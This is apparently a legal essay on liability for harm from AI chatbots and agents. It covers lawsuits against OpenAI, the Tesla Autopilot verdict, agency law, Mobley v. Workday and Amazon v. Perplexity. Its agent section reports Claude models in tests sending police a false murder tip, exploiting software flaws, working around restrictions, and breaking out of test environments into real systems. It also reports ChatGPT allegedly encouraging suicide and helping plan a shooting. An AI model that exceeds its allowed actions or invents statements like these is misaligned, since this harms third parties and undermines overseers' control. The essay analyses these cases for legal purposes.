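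The complaint includes a chart in which ChatGPT's reminders to consult a professional disappear as the user relies on it more often. The chart would be better evidence of causation if it showed that he had gone to a doctor when ChatGPT told him to. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor. That is relevant to whether he should have trusted ChatGPT, but he evidently did trust it.

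The medical question is simpler in the epilepsy suit that Law360 reported. Doctors know that stopping anti-seizure drugs can be fatal, so the patient's parents should have little trouble proving that the schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed for stopping them was dangerous. They would still have to show why she stopped, and the order of the messages might settle that. If ChatGPT suggested stopping, the output looks like the cause. If she had already decided to stop and asked only for a schedule, OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway, perhaps all at once, which is riskier.

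### When the user dies by suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's negligence, was the proximate cause of his death.

Judges have since made exceptions. A hospital or jail that has custody of someone at risk must take reasonable care to prevent suicide. A defendant can also be liable for negligently causing a mental illness that leaves the victim unable to resist a suicidal impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a person who intentionally causes someone serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim understood what he was doing.

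Families suing AI companies have tried to bring their cases within these exceptions or to avoid needing them. Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness, which could fit the exception for uncontrollable impulses. Megan Garcia instead relied on Florida's broader duty of care. In *Raine*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that Adam would be alive "if not for OpenAI and Sam Altman's intentional and reckless decisions", as Courthouse News reported. The word "intentional" recalls *Tate*, but releasing a product too early is not the same as intending to distress a customer.

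OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. That would be a strong defense if ChatGPT had merely failed to help, but the Raines allege that it encouraged Adam. If it did, his death was the danger that OpenAI's own self-harm rules addressed, and OpenAI could hardly call it an unforeseeable later event.

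OpenAI's point that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is not a complete defense either. Defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a company that pushes a vulnerable person into suicide is liable even if a less vulnerable person would not have been harmed. But Adam's history does make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT.

The family must also show that its proposed safeguards would have saved Adam. According to Courthouse News, his parents say OpenAI's moderation software gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of 0%. Software that ended a conversation whenever it detected danger would not have ended the conversation over that image. It would have done so over many of his earlier messages, but the jury would then have to decide whether he would have turned to his family, another chatbot or nobody.

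### When the user attacks someone else

Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, in the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting, and her complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm". State authorities had already disclosed some of the ChatGPT exchanges when she sued in May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The man accused of the shooting has pleaded not guilty. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

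OpenAI's motion to dismiss relies on foreseeability and the lack of a duty to warn. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Public reports showed no ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

OpenAI's argument about warnings addresses only part of her case. American law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person, but people have a duty not to contribute to the danger themselves. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners who found a traveling disc jockey. Teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it should have expected its contest to cause reckless driving.

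A Florida court need not follow *Weirum*, and murder is much harder to foresee than speeding. What OpenAI could have foreseen depends on the conversation. An attack is much easier to foresee from a series of questions that make sense only as preparation for one than from a single question about guns of the kind hunters also ask.

OpenAI could also argue that someone who had decided to kill would have done so without a chatbot. That would not fully answer Joshi's claim, because she has to prove what caused her husband's death, not the whole attack. If ChatGPT's output led the gunman to change his plans in a way that endangered more people, Chabba might have survived had the gunman kept to his original plan.

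The First Amendment could still be an obstacle. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession in Joshi's case.

The alleged connection is closer in the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes her heirs' claim that ChatGPT contributed to the delusions behind the killing. If it did, ChatGPT helped supply his motive, which makes it harder to argue that he would have killed her anyway.

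### Warning the police

The main exception to the rule about strangers comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could easily have identified. Campus police questioned the patient and let him go, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), so *Tarasoff* is of little help to Joshi.

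It may matter more in the California suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators thought her messages "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". The plaintiffs also allege that the investigators recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI says it did not learn until after the shooting that she had opened a second account.

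OpenAI denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December, but that is when a less redacted version became public. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) had reported dozens of such motions by 18 September.

The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because a therapist examines a few patients and can judge how serious their threats are, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. That difference is a good reason not to make OpenAI report every violent message, but a weaker excuse once trained employees have read the messages and recommended calling the police. OpenAI could still rely on *Thompson* if the user threatened nobody in particular.

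Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, the families must show that a warning in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. That depends on what the police would have done and whether the effect would have lasted. OpenAI wants the suits moved to Canada partly because much of the evidence about causation is there, where a California court cannot subpoena it (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)).

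OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that its safeguards often worked, but the refusals also mean that she kept asking, which made the danger easier to see. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports a stronger point for OpenAI, its statement that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer version and said she would switch to other tools. If that is accurate, ChatGPT's later outputs look less important, though the drop has no bearing on whether OpenAI should have called the police the previous June.

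A court can also act before anyone is hurt, when the plaintiff does not yet have to prove that an output caused an injury. In April 2026, a court issued a temporary order that kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account suspended. This is apparently the order that Volokh describes as cutting off a "mentally ill and dangerous user" for three weeks. Volokh asks whether a court could likewise make Google close someone's Gmail account, and whether it matters that the user was not a party to the case and could not defend his own right to free speech.

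A judge has more reason to see ChatGPT as part of the danger than Gmail, because ChatGPT composes text for its users and Gmail only delivers what they write. A more serious objection is that the user was absent, so nobody in court had his interests in mind. A suspension may also achieve little if the user opens another account, as Van Rootselaar did. But after such an order, OpenAI could not deny knowing about a threat to a particular woman, which would put it much closer to the position of the therapist in *Tarasoff*.

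### A driver and a machine: Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla* a jury divided the blame between the driver and an automated system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps with steering and speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). His car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

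Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. McGee was plainly careless, but his carelessness was not necessarily a superseding cause, because a company that sells automated driving can expect customers who trust the system to pay less attention. Tesla's advertising made this easier to argue. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

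The verdict came on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which leaves 67% for McGee. Florida generally makes defendants pay only their own share of compensatory damages. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The other compensatory figures in the table are calculated from that amount.

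| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | $42.6 million ÷ 0.33 | about $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | about $86 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | Not divided | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore punitive damages, which the jury did not reduce for McGee's share of the fault. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have told the appeals court that the trial judge failed to apply a Florida law limiting punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, and the punitive award would be $72 million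 too high. If it multiplies the full compensatory damages, the limit would be about $387 million, and the award would stand.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That is a fair point about punitive damages, but a defendant with a minority of the fault is still liable for its share.

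The verdict suggests that if a chatbot's user ignored good advice from other people, jurors might blame the user for most of the harm and still make the provider pay for the rest.

### Would it have happened anyway?

An engineer can use a car's speed to estimate whether an earlier warning or automatic braking would have prevented a crash. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 91 feet each second. No one can calculate what Adam Raine or Scott Winters would have done after a different answer. An expert can give the old messages to a safer model and see how it responds, but the real user would have reacted to the new response, so after one or two exchanges the conversation would no longer resemble the one in the log.

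The replay may not be possible. When a family sued over a fatal overdose, OpenAI's spokesperson said the exchanges took place on a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available (Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026)). However, OpenAI may still have a copy of that version.

Logs are better at showing what did happen. They can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a dangerous idea, and how soon the user acted on it. They do not record a quarrel at home or what the user read elsewhere. Psychiatrists can fill some of these gaps by interviewing relatives and reading medical records, a method called a psychological autopsy. But relatives who know how someone died may remember warning signs differently.

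Suits over antidepressants are probably the closest precedents, since they also concern a product that may have changed someone's state of mind. In *Tobin v. SmithKline Beecham* (2001), a Wyoming jury put 80% of the fault on the maker of Paxil after a man who had just started taking it killed three relatives and himself. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow lost because her husband's doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer provided, so stronger warnings would have made no difference. Megan Garcia avoided that problem by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, but she would have had to convince a jury of that.

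Drug cases also have population studies. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration combined trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking the drugs showed suicidal thinking or behavior, against 2% of those taking a placebo, and none died by suicide. If RR is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, the chance that the product caused a particular user's harm is roughly

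(RR − 1) ÷ RR

The relative risk in these trials is 2, which implies a 50% probability that the exposure caused a given person's harm. That is just short of "more likely than not", so some courts look for a relative risk above 2, although evidence about the individual can raise or lower the estimate.

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because people in despair may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. If a provider releases a new version to randomly chosen users a month before the others, researchers can make a better comparison between those two groups. Because suicide is rare, they would need millions of users, and they would have to link the provider's records to death certificates.

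An average could also hide deaths that a chatbot caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot talks 60 people out of suicide in a year and pushes 40 others into it. A population study would show 20 fewer deaths, which might be taken as evidence that the chatbot protects its users. The provider could use that result when a jury weighs the benefits of the design against its risks. The result would not disprove causation in the 40 families' cases, but each family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused their relative's death.

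## Applying the doctrines to AI agents

In most cases so far, a person read an output and acted on it. An AI agent itself takes a series of actions to carry out a task, so it can affect strangers before anyone has read what it wrote. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September.

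In an automated test, an Anthropic model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Anthropic's description quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

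Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or accessed data behind a paywall. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip was different because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

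Nobody could win a defamation, fraud or product liability suit over this tip, because it didn't name, persuade or injure anyone. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense when you know you have none. The tip fits that description well, but no person at Anthropic knew about it when the model sent it.

### If the tip had named someone

Suppose the model had written in a tip to the police, "I saw Walter Dunn from the hardware store running from the house that night." A detective reads the tip, questions Dunn twice and asks his neighbors about him. A building contractor hears of this and closes an account worth $60,000 a year to Dunn's store. Ten weeks after the tip, the AI company finds the message in its records and tells the police it was false.

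Attribution is easier here than in the chatbot cases. The company wrote the instructions, connected the model to live websites and ran the test itself, so there is no user or deployer to blame. Section 230 would not protect the company, since no web page had accused Dunn. The company could argue that it had not published the sentence because nobody there knew what it contained. That argument might succeed under Robert Post's definition of publication. Under the older definition, which includes communication by a negligent act, Dunn would argue that the company was careless to let the model send forms to strangers.

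Dunn's next obstacle is a protection, not specific to AI, that states give people who report crimes so that witnesses will come forward. In *Pawlowski v. Smorto* (1991), a Pennsylvania appeals court gave absolute protection to statements that people make to the police to have someone charged. But in *Schanne v. Addis* (2015), the state's Supreme Court refused to protect an accusation whose author had not meant it to start any proceedings. If the model was only filling in an example, no person meant to have Dunn charged, which would count against the company.

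As a private figure, Dunn has to prove negligence. He could point to simple precautions, such as blocking form submissions or running the test on saved copies of web pages. The list of forbidden actions would also help him, because it shows that the company had thought about what the model might do on live sites and left an obvious gap. After the real tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but a federal court would not let Dunn use a similar change to prove negligence.

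He could also argue that the company carelessly failed to check the test's results for ten weeks. He would have to prove causation separately for this claim. If the contractor closed the account in the third week, a weekly check would probably have saved it, but a check every three months would not have. When an agent works without supervision, a plaintiff may find it easier to criticize the schedule of checks than the design of the model.

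If Dunn were the mayor, he would probably lose, because no one at the company knew of the accusation until after the harm. The model's own text would not help him. In an assessment of earlier hacking incidents, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic edited a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think its targets were real. The model attacked them anyway, "despite acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm". A human hacker who acknowledged that in writing would have come close to admitting recklessness, but courts look for actual malice in a responsible person at the company. The assessment would be more useful to someone who sues over a later test, as evidence that staff knew they needed better containment.

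The detective's decision to investigate would not break the causal chain, since tip forms exist to prompt investigations. The company might escape liability if the police responded more drastically. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip alone did not justify frisking a man for a gun, so officers who broke down Dunn's door based only on a one-sentence tip would bear much of the blame.

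Fraud law would not help Dunn, because the police, not Dunn, relied on the false statement. Strict product liability would not help him either, because the company was testing its own system, not selling it, and he suffered no physical harm. The legal analysis changes when someone other than the company runs the agent.

| | Provider tests its own model | Business runs a licensed agent | Person runs an agent at home |
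|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose statement?** | The provider's | Probably the business's | Unsettled: the user's or the provider's |
| **Likely carelessness** | Access to live sites, late checks | Too much access, ignored complaints | Hard to show if the user followed the instructions |
| **Strict product liability** | Weak, because there was no sale | Possible against the provider for physical harm | Possible against the provider for physical harm |
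| **Able to pay?** | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |

Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share a job. An insurer's system might use one agent to search news reports, another to summarize them and a third to email the police. The search agent finds a "possible match" for a suspect, the summary drops "possible", and the email accuses a policyholder of arson. A court could find the insurer negligent for letting the system contact the police without a final check. The policyholder could not prove actual malice, because no employee knew about any of these steps.

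### What agency law requires

Agency law determines when a principal, the person who gives the orders and benefits from the work, is legally responsible for what an agent does. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes the requirements for agency from the Restatement of Agency: the principal agrees that the agent will act, the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents or does the work.

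An agent with authority can bind its principal to a contract. Suppose an office tells its AI purchasing assistant to spend no more than $500 on a chair, and the assistant orders one for $2,000. A human assistant would lack actual authority for that order, because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The seller might still hold the office to the order through apparent authority, if the office gave the seller reason to believe the assistant could place it.

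Actual authority depends partly on what the agent believed, so it fits an AI assistant badly because the law doesn't recognize the assistant as having beliefs. Apparent authority fits much better because it depends on what the other party believed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also lets "electronic agents" form contracts even if no person reviewed their actions. An office whose AI assistant orders a chair without permission could therefore have to pay for it, unless the seller should have realized that something was wrong.

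A separate rule covers injuries to strangers. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. For example, a pizza company is liable if its driver speeds to make a delivery and hits a cyclist. It normally isn't liable if the driver has abandoned the route to settle a private quarrel, because that serves none of the company's purposes.

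If courts applied this rule to AI agents, most of what Anthropic calls persistence would fall within the scope of the job. A model that breaks into a server to get a tool for its assignment resembles the speeding driver. The company could not avoid liability by showing that it had forbidden the method, since employers are often liable for shortcuts they have forbidden.

The comparison to employees fails in other ways. Employer liability requires that the employee committed a wrong, and a program cannot lie or act with malice in the legal sense. Employees can also lose their jobs, owe damages and go to prison, which gives them reasons to behave that a program lacks. The Restatement says that a computer program cannot be an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

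Users can still be liable under that last rule, because someone who uses an instrument is responsible for using it carefully. A business would have to justify giving a program access to its bank account or its customers' email. But a business that took care would not be liable for harm the program caused, although it would be liable if a careless employee caused the same harm.

### Mobley v. Workday

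Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

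In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, partly agreed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue claims that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups. She reasoned that Workday was not "simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria, because its software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, an employer that used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over forty would not have made the spreadsheet's vendor its agent.

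In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide group action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In June 2026 the court allowed theories of disability discrimination based on possible stand-ins for illness, such as employment gaps, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Another firm, Duane Morris, notes that the decision was on a motion to dismiss, not a final ruling. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has also approved notifying possible group members and ordered Workday to produce its customer list.

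Chang ends by saying that the algorithm was always the agent. That goes further than the ruling or the essay's own argument, both of which treat Workday, the company, as the agent. The surviving claims did not require intent. *Mobley* shows how a company can be liable for what its software does under a statute that bases liability on effects and names agents as possible defendants. Dunn could not use this theory because defamation law has no equivalent provision.

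The theory is weakest on control. Employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them applied, so it is odd to say that Workday works under their control. Chang replies that employers keep the right to cancel the contract, turn off features, audit the results and override a rejection, and that a principal need not use its right of control. A lawyer is also a client's agent, although the client cannot direct the lawyer's professional judgment. The comparison with lawyers is reasonable, but the power to cancel should count for little, since customers have the same power over their electricity company.

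Chang's more useful idea is to ask who makes the decision in practice. Some of Workday's tools only recommend candidates, and a recruiter has the final say. Chang would treat Workday as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the recommendation. *Walters* is at the other extreme, because Frederick Riehl chose the questions and judged the answers himself.

The same test would help with AI agents that ask for permission. A manager who approves 200 steps in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to check a refund against a contract, so a court should give little weight to these approvals. Chang would not extend liability to a publisher of open models, because an employer that downloads and runs a model has not delegated anything to the publisher. If the model wrongly rejected someone, that person could sue only the employer.

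### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns software that acts for consumers, whereas the vendor in *Mobley* makes decisions for businesses. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it did not allow this. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

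Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026)). They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals for delegating their shopping. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court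 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), so the suit continues in the trial court without the injunction.

The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. If a court extended the reasoning to torts, the user would often be the wrong person to sue. Someone who asks an agent to "complain about the plumber" may not know that it has posted an invented story about stolen jewelry, while the provider would have trained the model and might have received complaints about similar posts.

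Describing the agent as a tool also leaves out some of the provider's role. Ropes & Gray explains that the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how providers help their users, and to treat a provider as the responsible actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. That would bring the result close to *Mobley*, but it could also produce inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits.

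### Judging conduct instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the people and companies that design and use AI by objective standards instead of looking for a guilty mind. Courts would sometimes presume that designers and users intended the foreseeable results of the AI's actions, but would more often ask whether they took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human worker with an AI should not lighten anyone's duty.

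A reasonableness standard would help plaintiffs most in fraud cases. Suppose a mattress shop's AI agent rushed a customer into buying by inventing a deadline. She could recover without proving that a manager knew about it. She would only have to show that a reasonable shop would have expected the agent to invent offers and would have prevented it.

The best objection to the proposal is that fraud carries heavier penalties than carelessness because the wrongdoer meant to deceive. A fraud rule based only on reasonable care would punish negligent misrepresentation as fraud. Legislatures could help the customer more directly by extending negligent misrepresentation to consumer purchases, without treating a careless shop as a fraud. The proposal also cannot help public figures in defamation cases unless the Supreme Court changes its reading of the Constitution, which requires them to prove actual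 malice. It adds little for Dunn, who already has to prove only negligence.

### Employer-style liability and dangerous activities

A rule that treated the AI company like an employer would help Dunn more, because he would no longer need to show that the company had set up its test carelessly. The court would ask whether a human employee who sent the same tip while doing the same task would have committed a wrong. An employee who accuses a stranger of fleeing a murder scene with no basis is at least negligent, so the company would be liable.

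This rule is hard to apply because it is unclear which company counts as the employer. The provider shaped the model's behavior in training, while the deployer gave it the task and the passwords. Courts face a version of this problem when one firm lends a worker to another, and they usually ask who controlled the work at the time. For an AI agent, that test would tend to make the deployer liable, even if the harm came from a flaw in the model that the deployer could not have found. Making both companies liable would protect victims better, and the two could then divide the cost by contract. Chang notes that Workday, which has more than ten thousand customers, already negotiates such terms with them. A small business would probably have to accept whatever terms the provider offered.

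A stricter rule already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Anyone who carries on such an activity is liable for the physical harm it causes, however careful they were. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

Most AI agents would fail both parts of that test, because offices use them to book travel and answer email, and the harm they cause is usually financial. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railroad car, partly because ordinary care could have prevented it. A simple block on form submissions would have prevented the Philadelphia tip, so negligence law seems adequate in that case.

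The argument for strict liability is stronger when a company trains models to break into computers or tests their ability to do so, because few businesses run such tests and the danger may remain even if they take care. ABC News reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and entered the real systems of three organizations. An advocacy group has sued OpenAI over a similar intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. But the existing strict liability rule covers physical harm, so a legislature would have to extend it to stolen data and computer failures.

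### Records and the withdrawn European directive

Each of these rules works only if the victim can find out what happened. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had written the tip until Anthropic told them. A duty to keep logs would require providers and deployers to record an agent's instructions, the pages it read, each action and any human approval. Agents might also have to identify themselves to the websites they visit, which Perplexity declined to let its Assistant do.

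The EU's AI Act provides for logging in systems it classes as high-risk and generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days, so six months would have been long enough. It might be too short for a job applicant who learns a year later that software rejected her.

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping an agent's logs for a long time. A log may contain the user's emails, medical appointments and bank balance, along with messages from people who never agreed to deal with an AI. Long storage also makes the log more attractive to thieves. A sensible rule could set a longer retention period for the record of actions than for the full text, although a defamation plaintiff would need the text.

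A log helps a plaintiff only if the plaintiff can get it. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

The directive would also have made part of causation easier to prove. If a victim had shown that the company was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output and that the output caused the damage, the victim could have asked the court to presume that the fault caused the output. Adam Raine's parents would still have had to show that ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death, but they would have had less trouble showing that a particular failure at OpenAI produced those replies.

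The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes rules on disclosure and presumptions, but it covers only injury, property damage and lost data. In Europe, Dunn would have to sue under national law for the harm to his reputation and the loss of his customer.

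### Two bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the question *Garcia* left open by classifying AI systems as products, and it would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and, in some circumstances, deployers. As introduced, the bill also includes financial and reputational harm, so it would cover many victims whom ordinary product liability does not. They would still have to prove that the system was defective or had inadequate warnings, and that this caused the harm. The bill is also poorly suited to cases where a developer is testing a model it has not sold.

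The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, addresses AI agents more directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule would make Dunn's case much simpler, because he could rely on the fact that nobody intended the tip.

The word "unintended" could be hard to apply when a user tells an agent to ruin a rival's reputation, because the user intended the result and the developer did not. A court would have to decide whether the developer is liable for that harm too. If it is, the developer becomes an insurer against its customers' crimes. If it is not, a developer could escape liability by pointing to a vague instruction from the user. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Neither bill was law in early December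 2026.

### Suing the software

If an AI system were a legal person, a victim could sue it even when no human was at fault. Companies are already legal persons, and they can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits without having minds. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law could let software effectively control a company. A 2026 proposal in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, concerns firms that run autonomously.

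In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic persons" as a way to hold sophisticated robots liable for damage. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the next year. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

The main objection to making AI agents legal persons is that a judgment against software is worth only as much as the software owns. A business could put a risky agent into a separate company with $10,000 in its account, collect the profits each month, and leave victims to sue the empty company. Courts sometimes make owners pay when they have abused a company in this way, but the victim has to prove the abuse. Personhood would protect victims only if the law also required the firm to hold enough money or insurance to cover their claims. That requirement would then provide most of the protection, and the law could impose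 it on human-run companies without creating a new kind of person.

### Losses larger than the company

Lack of money is a problem for ordinary companies too. Suppose a startup has $20 million and runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage. On average, the damage is

$2 billion ÷ 1,000 = $2 million a year.

The startup can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is

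$20 million ÷ 1,000 = $20,000 a year.

A safeguard that cost $300,000 a year and removed the risk would be well worth it for everyone else, but the startup would lose money by buying it. Raising damages would not change this, because the startup could not pay them. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. If the startup had to buy $500 million of cover, a fair premium for this risk would be about $500,000 a year. An insurer that could verify the safeguard should charge far less to a company that had it, so the startup would save money by installing it. Victims would still bear the remaining $1.5 billion.

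Insurers may struggle to offer such policies. They set car premiums using records of millions of past accidents, but few comparable records exist for AI agents. Car accidents also mostly happen one at a time, whereas a bad update to a popular model could cause thousands of businesses to make claims in the same week. An insurer that covered many of those businesses might fail when they needed it.

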